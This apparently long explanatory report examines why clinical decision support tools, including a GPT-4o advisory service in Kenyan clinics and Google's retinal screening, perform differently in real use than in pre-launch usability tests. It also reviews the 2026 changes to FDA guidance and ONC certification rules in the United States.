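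In the live version, a clinician who ordered any test for embolism saw a box where she could indicate whether she was considering that diagnosis. Answering yes opened the calculator. For low-risk patients it offered only a D-dimer, but she could dismiss the calculator at any time and order any test she wanted. The hospital had chosen the late trigger, which residents in 2015 expected to influence them less, and had included the easy dismissal they had asked for.

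Clinicians' most basic objection in the interviews was that they already took the Wells criteria into account. One said, "I have done the scoring in my head." Richardson doubts that memory is reliable enough for seven items with different weights. In a survey about a simpler rule, for ankle injuries, about 90% of clinicians said they used it always or most of the time, but only 31% could correctly name its four components.

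Clinicians also feared missing an embolism, less because it could harm the patient than because it might lead to an internal review or a lawsuit. Only one of the 12 knew of an emergency clinician who had been sued for missing one. Others mentioned time pressure, patients who expected a scan, and colleagues who wanted one. Some distrusted the score because it leaves out known risk factors such as contraceptive pills.

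When few patients have a clot, a larger share of positive results are false, just as most of the older mammography software's marks were wrong when cancer was rare. The patient's risk before the scan therefore matters when interpreting a positive result. A few clinicians thought it didn't matter once they had a scan, because the scan either shows a clot or it doesn't.

Some of these barriers had surfaced in 2015, when residents complained about clicks, said the tool would not override their own judgement, and ordered too many tests for patients played by actors. But each session involved only one resident and an actor, so it could hardly show how much supervisors, departmental review and lawyers affect the decision to scan.

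Richardson cites an estimate that clinicians adopt only about 10% of decision support software in general. Earlier work at Northwell found that clinicians who did use the embolism tool ordered CT scans more selectively, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

### The same scores in two trials

Adoption can also change greatly when a tool moves to new clinics. The integrated clinical prediction rules are rule-based scores for throat infections and pneumonia, like those Richardson and colleagues used to compare think-aloud and near-live testing.

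McGinn, McCullagh and colleagues reported the first trial in *Efficacy of an Evidence-Based Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care Practices* (2013). Clinicians completed the tool in 57.5% of visits and prescribed fewer antibiotics than a control group. Press and colleagues attribute the high adoption of an earlier pneumonia tool partly to its triggers, which could respond to the patient's complaint, the diagnosis, the orders or a combination.

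A second trial tested the scores in 33 practices in two health systems. Mann, Hess and colleagues reported in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Antibiotic Prescribing for Acute Respiratory Infections* (2020) that clinicians completed the tool in 6.9% of eligible visits. The intervention group prescribed antibiotics in 35% of visits, compared with 36% in the control group. Any difference in how the two trials counted eligible visits is unlikely to explain the eightfold drop in completion. The first trial took place in a single urban practice, so clinicians there may have had closer contact with the people who built the tool.

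### Embolism tools that changed which tests doctors ordered

Two hospitals in Calgary had a better result, though not the one the developers expected from their tests. In *Deployment of a human-centred clinical decision support system for pulmonary embolism*, Altabbaa, Flemons and colleagues describe a rule-based tool that went through several rounds of usability testing and redesign. In an early experiment with simulated cases, 30 physicians received either the tool or a refresher lecture, and both groups improved substantially. Pilot testing suggested that the tool would raise adherence to guidelines by 15 percentage points. Adherence is the number of correct diagnostic steps divided by the number the guideline requires.

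On the wards, a small window with a link to the tool appeared whenever someone ordered a test for embolism. The team compared 203 investigations before the launch with 168 after it. Median adherence rose from 0.60 to 0.63, about a fifth of the gain in the pilot, and the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). However, doctors ordered different tests after the launch.

| | Before | After | p |
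|---|---|---|---|
| D-dimer | 55.7% | 42.9% | 0.014 |
| CT scan of the lung's arteries | 75.4% | 61.9% | 0.005 |
| Ventilation–perfusion scan, another way to look for clots | 9.9% | 17.9% | 0.025 |
| Embolism found | 15.3% | 23.8% | 0.037 |

Ventilation–perfusion scans may have replaced some of the CT scans, so total imaging probably fell by less than CT use did. The study had no control group over the same period. Patients seen after the launch were somewhat more likely to have a clot, and the doctors had received monthly talks and reminder cards along with the software. The tool may well have helped, but a before–after comparison can't separate its effect from these changes.

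Altabbaa and colleagues also report that, after the launch, median adherence was 0.80 when doctors documented a Wells score and 0.60 when they did not. This difference is weak evidence that the tool works when doctors use it, because documenting the score itself earns adherence points, and doctors who documented it may also have been more thorough in other ways.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, relied less on doctors' willingness to open a tool, because its tool appeared when they ordered a CT scan for pulmonary embolism. A positive D-dimer from the previous two days allowed the order to proceed. According to Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces use of CT for pulmonary embolism*, a panel designed the tool in two weeks and launched it at nine hospitals in June 2022. Scans fell by about 17%, from 2,943 in the year before to 2,429 in the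 year after, while the share that found a clot did not change significantly. The hospitals introduced the tool because of a worldwide shortage of the contrast dye these scans require, and the shortage alone would have been a reason to order fewer.

### Advice that clinicians see and advice they follow

A simple product separates non-use from override:

share of advice followed = share seen × share followed once seen.

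In the Wisconsin simulation, the instructions fixed the first term at 100%. The physicians followed the displayed recommendation in 152 of 160 decisions, so the second term and the product were both 95%.

Suppose doctors on duty open the tool for 20% of patients (an invented figure) and follow its advice 95% of the time, as physicians did in the simulation. Out of 1,000 patients with a suspected embolism, they would follow the advice for 0.20 × 0.95 × 1,000 = 190. Improving the advice until doctors always followed it would raise that number only to 200, while getting them to open the tool twice as often would raise it to 380. Further testing to refine the recommendation would therefore be of little use to this hospital.

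An unavoidable pop-up would raise the first term to 100% but lower the second from 95%, because the doctors who open a tool voluntarily are probably those who want its advice. Suppose doctors would follow the advice for only 15% of the other 800 patients if they had to look at it. They would then follow it for 190 + 0.15 × 800 = 310 of the 1,000 patients, so the second term would drop to 31% even though no doctor had become less willing to follow the advice. A hospital that tracked only overrides would conclude that the tool had become much worse, when doctors were following its advice for 120 more patients. The 690 rejected pop-ups could also annoy doctors and make them ignore other warnings, which this calculation leaves out.

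*Survey of PE risk stratification methods in the ED* gives some idea of why clinicians don't use a tool that is available to them. Emergency clinicians at several sites named 82 barriers to using the embolism calculator in their record system. Sixteen were difficulty finding it and 14 were not knowing about it or being unfamiliar with it, which together make up 37% of the answers. Preference for clinical intuition made up 9%. A test in which a researcher opens the tool for the participant removes those 30 barriers.

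The vignette experiments and the Imperial College simulation also removed them, by always showing the advice. To measure the first term, researchers would have to give clinicians a patient and a working record system, not mention the tool, and count how many open it. Even that might overestimate use, because study participants tend to explore a system more than they would on a shift.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

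Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. In February 2024, it added a button called AI Consult to its record system. The button sends the visit's notes, without the patient's identity, to the language model GPT-4o, which comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Penda's clinical team had tested the model locally and trained the staff. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied its use at 16 clinics from July to September 2024.

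Clinicians used the tool in 46.8% of 78,366 visits. By September, the share was 81% at one clinic and 41% at another. Both clinics had the same software, so a test of the display could not have revealed what caused the difference.

A panel of physicians then reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had chosen the most detailed of the tool's four prompts. The panel judged that 99% of the advice agreed with local guidelines, but clinicians changed the record in response in only 38% of these visits. If that held for all the prompts, the tool led to a change in about 18% of all visits (0.468 × 0.38). This estimate is rough because clinicians may have opened the tool for harder patients. Many visits also needed no change, since the panel found no risk in either the original or the final notes in 55% of the reviewed visits.

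Real notes also exposed errors that tidy test cases would probably have missed. Clinicians wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model took it to mean female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Such errors occurred in only 3.4% of responses, but in a parallel study of users' experience, clinicians said that advice unsuited to local conditions reduced their confidence in the tool.

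Agweyu and colleagues' most worrying conclusion is that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the 1,469 responses, and clinicians' final notes wholly or partly reflected 67 of these (58%). Clinicians followed only 22% of the advice that would have reduced a risk in their original notes, or about 25% counting only visits in which the reviewers explicitly found the guidance helpful. Agweyu and colleagues found no patients who had come to harm as a result of the advice.

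The two percentages are not really comparable, because following helpful advice required a change and following harmful advice often did not. An audit of the responses flagged as major safety concerns found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then changed nothing would count as having followed harmful advice. If clinicians left 62% of records unchanged whatever the advice, they would "follow" 62% of the harmful advice that merely endorsed their plan and at most 38% of the helpful advice, even if they never read any of it. The real figures are close enough to this pattern that inertia could explain much of the difference. As in the Madrid study, showing how many of the errors came from the AI would require a group whose advice stayed hidden.

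Penda later replaced the button with a version that checks the record automatically as the clinician works and shows a green, yellow or red signal, so clinicians mostly no longer have to decide whether to open the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version at 15 clinics. OpenAI, which makes the model, took part in the study.

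At first, clinicians who saw the red warnings left one unresolved at the end of roughly 35–40% of visits, about the same share as colleagues for whom the software ran invisibly. Penda then got experienced colleagues to promote the tool and gave clinicians feedback on how they used it. The share fell to about 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed near 40% among the others. Clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that cleared the warnings, since the model's own ratings determined whether a warning was resolved. But independent physicians also found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

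A simulation before launch would have measured the clinicians' first reaction and predicted that they would ignore many of the warnings. That prediction would have been right for the first few weeks. The later improvement seems to have depended heavily on how Penda introduced the tool, which a test of the interface does not include.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

In an older case, Google had thoroughly tested the accuracy of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, but not how the model would work in clinics. It had performed very well on stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses using it at 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

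The system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs because they were not clear enough. Many clinics had no room they could darken, so the photographs were poorer than the model required. Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong with the eye. Slow internet connections delayed uploads and lengthened queues. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because the patients might face a long and unnecessary journey.

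About a fifth of the photographs produced no advice, so the loss in the product above occurred before there was anything to follow or override. A day of simulated screening in one of these clinics, using its own lamps and internet connection, would very likely have exposed both problems.

### Tests and outcomes side by side

The tools below are not a representative sample, because teams that test a tool and then study its use care more than most about whether people use it. Adoption of other tools may well be lower.

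| Tool | What the team tested before launch | What the test predicted | What happened in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin embolism tool (rule-based) | Decisions, speed and ratings of 32 physicians on written cases | Better and faster decisions, high satisfaction; interviews warned of poor fit with workflow | Ratings stayed high, use was low, and workflow was the main barrier |
| New York embolism tool (rule-based) | Think-aloud and near-live sessions with seven residents | Likely use if the tool appeared at the right moment; disagreement over intermediate-risk patients | Clinicians relied on their own judgement and feared missing a clot |
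| Throat and pneumonia scores (rule-based) | Think-aloud and near-live sessions, then a first trial | Use in more than half of visits, fewer antibiotics | Use in 6.9% of eligible visits in the second trial, no fewer antibiotics |
| Calgary embolism tool (rule-based) | Usability and simulated cases | Adherence to guidelines up by 15 points | Adherence up by 3 points (not significant), fewer D-dimers and CT scans |
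| Penda's AI Consult, first version (language model) | Local testing by Penda's clinical team | Advice suitable for the clinics | Mostly sound advice, opened in 47% of visits; 38% of reviewed records changed |
| Google's retinal screening (machine learning) | Accuracy on stored photographs | Accurate screening on the spot | No grade for 21% of photographs, delays, some nurses discouraged patients |

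## Why decision support software often goes live without this testing

In the United States, the first reason is that FDA expects usability evidence only for medical devices, and Congress has excluded much decision support software from that category.

### The four criteria of the Cures Act

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software that meets four criteria is not a device, so its maker doesn't have to submit it to FDA or follow the design rules that require usability work. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not binding, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The table applies the criteria to two of the agency's examples. One program lists treatment options for patients with end-stage kidney disease, and the other searches a patient's record for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician.

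| Criterion | Kidney treatment list | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment | Met: uses the diagnosis, test results and demographics in the record | Met: uses information in the record |
| 2. Displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical knowledge | Met | Met |
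| 3. Supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations | Met: offers options from practice guidelines | Not met: gives a specific diagnostic output |
| 4. Is meant to let her review the basis of the advice herself, so that she does not rely primarily on it | Met: names the guidelines, shows how the patient matches them and flags missing data | Not met: she has too little time to review it |
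| Result | Not a device | Device |

Small differences can determine whether software counts as a device. FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses those readings fails the first criterion. In another example, a program ranks treatments for depression much as the kidney program lists its options, but it is a device because its maker does not supply the full reports of the clinical studies or show which of them best match the patient.

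The Imperial College display would be a device, since it recommends doses for the coming hour. The Wisconsin embolism tool is harder to classify. It works mostly from recorded findings and a published score that doctors can check, but it recommends one specific next step, and FDA might consider a suspected clot in an emergency department too urgent for doctors to review the recommendation independently.

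The fourth criterion depends on the maker's intent. A company can meet it by giving doctors the means to check the software's advice, and the law does not require anyone to measure whether doctors check it. FDA says developers "may need to perform usability testing" to find out whether their software meets this criterion. But a company that considers its software exempt from FDA regulation doesn't have to submit it, so FDA would not normally learn whether the company tested it.

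### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January.

| Subject | 2022 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Failed criterion 3 | Still fails, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
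| Urgent decisions | Led to failure under criterion 3 | Lead to failure under criterion 4 |
| Automation bias | A factor under criterion 3 | A factor under criterion 4 |

Lawyers disagreed about how far FDA had relaxed its oversight. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the agency removed its discussion of automation bias and urgency, which widened the range of exempt software. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* says FDA moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental.

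The guidance supports the second reading. Under the fourth criterion, FDA's definition of automation bias covers both following wrong advice and failing to act because nothing prompted the user. FDA also says that the bias grows when users have no time to consider other information, and that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the criterion.

National Law Review noted that FDA's 6 January version still tied urgency to the third criterion in at least one place, possibly by oversight. FDA deleted one such reference on 29 January, but it still cites "Criterion 3 or 4" together with urgency in several examples, including the sepsis alarm.

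In practice, software for urgent decisions still counts as a device. FDA says it will not enforce the device rules for a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it intends to regulate the same program if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

The change on single recommendations matters more. Under this policy, which FDA calls enforcement discretion, a program may still legally be a device, but its maker can sell it without meeting the device requirements. The policy applies when only one option is clinically appropriate, but ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* points out that FDA does not define when that is the case. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier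 antibiotics. Doctors often have several reasonable antibiotics to choose from, so makers may interpret the "only one option" condition generously.

The 2022 version favoured lists, presumably because a list seems to leave the doctor freer to judge. Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because physicians made the best decisions with a single recommendation and showed clearer signs of over-reliance with lists. Six cases cannot settle the policy, but they suggest that counting the options on a screen is a poor substitute for testing how doctors respond to it.

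### The argument over lighter rules

According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), FDA wants wider use of digital health products, especially those with AI, and faster entry to the market. There is also a legal argument for loosening the guidance, since the four criteria in the Act mention neither urgency nor the number of options. In 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned FDA to withdraw the earlier guidance, saying it went beyond the law.

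Review also makes patients wait for a useful tool while its maker prepares a submission. One of FDA's examples of exempt software warns a doctor who prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, that the patient's potassium is low. Requiring a validation test with 15 doctors for every such warning would be hard to justify.

FDA itself describes automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, so critics can argue that a doctor with time to review the advice may still not review it. The criteria also depend much more on the software's inputs, its urgency and what it discloses than on how badly a mistake could hurt someone. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs can be exempt if the doctor has time to read the studies behind the ranking, even though a poor choice could shorten a patient's life.

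FDA does ask developers to pay some attention to the interface. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds a much stronger emphasis on usability than in 2022, including advice to put the details that matter for the decision first and avoid overloading the reader. A company could check whether its software does this by watching a handful of doctors use it, without a full submission. The argument for exempting low-risk software from FDA review is much stronger than the argument for not testing it.

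### Certified health records

Much decision support runs inside electronic health record systems, for which the US has separate rules. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certifying these systems. Vendors can sell uncertified software, but hospitals and doctors need certified systems to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. In a survey cited in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system in 2024.

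One criterion, "safety-enhanced design", required vendors to follow a user-centred design process for functions where mistakes are dangerous, such as ordering drugs and decision support. They also had to run a validation ("summative") test and publish the results. This made usability evidence available for software that FDA does not regulate.

In *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards*, Ratwani, Benda and colleagues (2015) checked vendors' compliance. They looked for the reports of 50 leading vendors and found 41. All 41 products had passed certification, but 14 vendors (34%) had not met the requirement to state which design process they used. Twenty-six (63%) had tested with fewer than the 15 people recommended in federal usability guidance, and only nine (22%) had included at least 15 participants with clinical backgrounds.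 Seven had included no physicians, and two had used their own employees as participants.

ONC later set a minimum of ten participants. If none of the ten makes an error, the result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10), the same calculation as for validation tests). The tests also covered the vendor's own version of each function, so they could show whether a doctor can read and dismiss an alert, but not whether she would believe a particular hospital's deterioration score.

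In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the criterion in a set of changes known as HTI-5. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC reasoned that vendors had widely adopted the underlying practices, few people used the published material, and the administrative costs were no longer worthwhile.

The final rule of 28 October 2026 goes less far. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, ONC kept the criterion but removed the summative testing and the reports, so vendors now attest that they follow the required design process. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for some parts that take effect on 1 January 2027.

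Vendors' design practices may well have improved since 2015. But Ratwani and colleagues could find the gaps only because vendors had to publish their reports. Once vendors can simply attest that they did the testing, outsiders can't repeat the audit, and a hospital that wants to know how many nurses tried the ordering screen will have to ask the vendor.

ONC also removed the "model card" for predictive tools supplied with certified records. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the card covered a tool's intended users and patients, known risks, training data and external validation. A hospital could have used the card to design a test, for example by including a patient from a group on which nobody had validated the model, though the card was not itself a usability report.

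ONC defended the change by citing developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. A doctor on a shift has little reason to look up how a model was trained, but the card is much more useful to the committee that decides whether to install the model.

The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI themselves. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save more than $1.5 billion. ONC assumes developers will invest their savings in new technology rather than cut prices, so hospitals may have to do more checking without paying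 less for the software. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6.

### What hospitals check before they switch a model on

*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that made their record system. Of all the hospitals using models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to have run these checks.

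Hospitals' use and evaluation of predictive AI appear to be rising. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), ONC reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, roughly four-fifths evaluated it for accuracy and about three-quarters for bias.

Analysts can answer both survey questions, on accuracy and bias, using past records alone. A hospital could therefore report both checks even if none of its nurses or doctors had seen the display, so the surveys don't show how many hospitals test the interface. Probably fewer do so than check accuracy, because interface testing takes clinicians' time as well as data, and poorer hospitals already struggle to check accuracy and bias.

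### Not done or not published

Reviews of published evidence contain little about usability. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices and found that 126 had been evaluated only on retrospective data. *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana, Shung and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 randomised trials and found that investigators had not analysed the system's errors in 38 of them. The 2026 review of emergency medicine found that one study in 20 had used simulation before launch.

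None of this shows that the other teams skipped usability testing. A device maker may have kept its full validation report in its own files, or sent it to FDA, which then reduced it to one sentence in the public summary. The audits of these summaries have also mostly counted accuracy studies, so they are poor evidence of whether the teams tested usability.

When a trial report doesn't mention this testing, the omission is somewhat stronger evidence that none was done, because investigators who had watched nurses misread a score would have good reason to mention it when explaining their results. But many journals limit the length of papers, and a hospital may never report informal sessions with a few colleagues.

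The certification reports are better evidence, because vendors had to publish what they did. The 14 vendors that failed to name a design process may only have left that field blank, but the 26 that reported tests with fewer than 15 people did run tests that small. Software outside both certification and FDA review usually has no document to check, so only a direct survey of vendors and hospitals could show how often they test it.

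Even software that counts as a medical device can reach wards without regulatory review. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) studied a model that Epic supplied with its record system. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it, apparently without FDA clearance. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Testing the screen with a realistic share of false alarms might have shown hospitals how staff would respond to them, though it could not have corrected the model.

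### Cost and clinicians' time

The time, staff and equipment needed for testing depend heavily on the method. The Imperial College simulation took up to 28.5 hours of physicians' time and required a room, a mannequin and a researcher to play the nurse. Few hospitals could run a simulation like that for every new alert.

The think-aloud test in Minnesota exposed serious problems and needed at most 7.5 hours of clinicians' time. Even with several days of analysis, such a test costs little compared with training hundreds of staff to use a faulty screen. Cost is a good reason not to build a simulated ward for a minor tool, but it is a weak reason to skip testing altogether.

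Who pays for testing matters as well as how much it costs. A vendor that skips testing saves money immediately, while the hospital later deals with wasted clicks, retraining and harm. The hospital may not notice these losses, because nobody bills it for the time doctors lose to a confusing alert.

### Changes after purchase

A vendor can test only the version it ships. Hospitals then choose which patients trigger an alert, at what score, whose inbox it goes to and how it is worded.

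These choices can matter a great deal. In *A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records* (2018), Ratwani, Savage and colleagues asked 12 to 15 emergency physicians at each of four hospitals to do the same six tasks, most of them drug, test or imaging orders. Two hospitals used Epic and two used Cerner, another large record system. For some tasks, physicians at one site took about nine times as long as those at another. When physicians prescribed a steroid in gradually decreasing doses, the error rate ranged from 17% to 50% across the sites. The tasks did not involve AI, but AI recommendations often lead to orders like these.

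A vendor's clean test result may therefore mean little once the hospital has set up the software. The hospital could check its own setup without repeating the whole test, by asking five of its nurses and doctors to complete the riskiest tasks and then correcting whatever confuses them.

Model updates add to the testing required. If a vendor changes a model every three months, a validation test with 15 doctors each time would take 60 sessions a year. A team could instead keep a standard set of cases, some with wrong advice from the model, and run it with a few clinicians whenever the model's pattern of errors changes noticeably. This smaller test would miss small shifts in how much clinicians rely on the model. It would also need new participants or new cases each time, since a doctor who remembers a planted error can't be fairly tested on it again.

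### Who has the duty to test

The vendor can say the hospital chose the threshold, and the hospital can say it bought a finished product. Each has some justification, and each may assume the other has tested the display. The doctor who makes the final decision must then catch errors that neither looked for.

With HTI-5, whether this testing happens will depend more on contracts. Legal 500 advises providers to review their licence and service agreements, because many former certification requirements will survive only if customers insist on them. A contract could require the vendor to hand over its usability report, name the tasks that users failed, and list the local settings that would make the results invalid. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate this, but a small rural hospital that gets its models from its health record vendor has little bargaining power.

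FDA's quality rules make device makers responsible for this testing. For exempt software and models that a hospital builds itself, someone has to assign it. If the data science team is responsible for accuracy and the IT department for installation, a display can easily go live without anyone having watched a nurse use it.

### The belief that a silent trial is enough

Hospitals have reason to prefer a silent trial, which takes almost no clinical time, exposes patients to little risk and produces figures that a committee can compare with a target. A team that has run a model silently for six months may feel that it has already tested the tool on its own wards, although nobody there has seen the model's advice.

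The trial's results are still useful for planning a test of the display. Suppose a deterioration model produces 40 alerts a week while running silently, of which eight are correct. The team can build a simulation in which one alert in five is correct and the wrong ones are the model's actual mistakes. Those mistakes are likely to be more varied and harder to recognise than the extreme doses in the Imperial College experiment. This adds little work, because the team already has to review the alerts to judge the model's accuracy.

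### Whether a careful live rollout teaches more

Some developers and hospitals argue that they learn faster by starting with one ward, watching closely and fixing what goes wrong. They have a point. Only live use shows whether clinicians open a tool on a busy shift, and at Penda Health much of the improvement came from coaching after the launch.

Testing in live use works especially well when mistakes are harmless. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) describes how a New York hospital system completed ten randomised projects within a year. One compared two wordings of a prompt about helping patients stop smoking, and clinicians who saw one of them prescribed significantly more medication. The prompt appeared often and its effect was quick to measure, so the hospital learned more than it would have from a simulation,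 and at lower cost. The worst likely outcome was that a patient missed a reminder.

A live pilot is much less informative than a simulation about how doctors respond to rare, dangerous advice. If a dosing tool gives 200 recommendations in its first month and 2% are unsafe, doctors will see four unsafe doses. Even if they rejected all four, the true rate at which they follow unsafe advice could still be as high as 53% (the upper 95% confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/4)). The hospital would need thousands of recommendations to see as many unsafe doses as the Imperial College team did, and any unsafe dose that doctors accepted would reach a patient. Staff would also struggle to recognise the unsafe doses, because a patient's progress seldom shows whether a dose was right.

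In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals to have a rule-based alert shown to their clinicians or not. Overall, the alert made no significant difference to whether patients' kidneys got worse, they needed dialysis, or they died. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the other group. The reason is unclear, and chance may explain part of the difference because this subgroup had only 765 patients.

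A simulation would probably not have predicted this, because the alert only pointed out a diagnosis and the harm, if real, came from what clinicians did over the following days. Live use revealed more in this case, but the investigators could see the difference only because they had a control group. A hospital that switched the alert on and watched closely would have had little reason to suspect the software when patients died, because some very ill patients die every month.

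A rollout can replace simulation when the worst likely error is minor or easy to reverse, the tool is used often enough for problems to show up quickly, and the hospital has a comparison group and is prepared to switch the tool off. A prompt about smoking meets these conditions, but a display that recommends vasopressor doses does not, so its first users should encounter its worst advice in a simulation with a mannequin.
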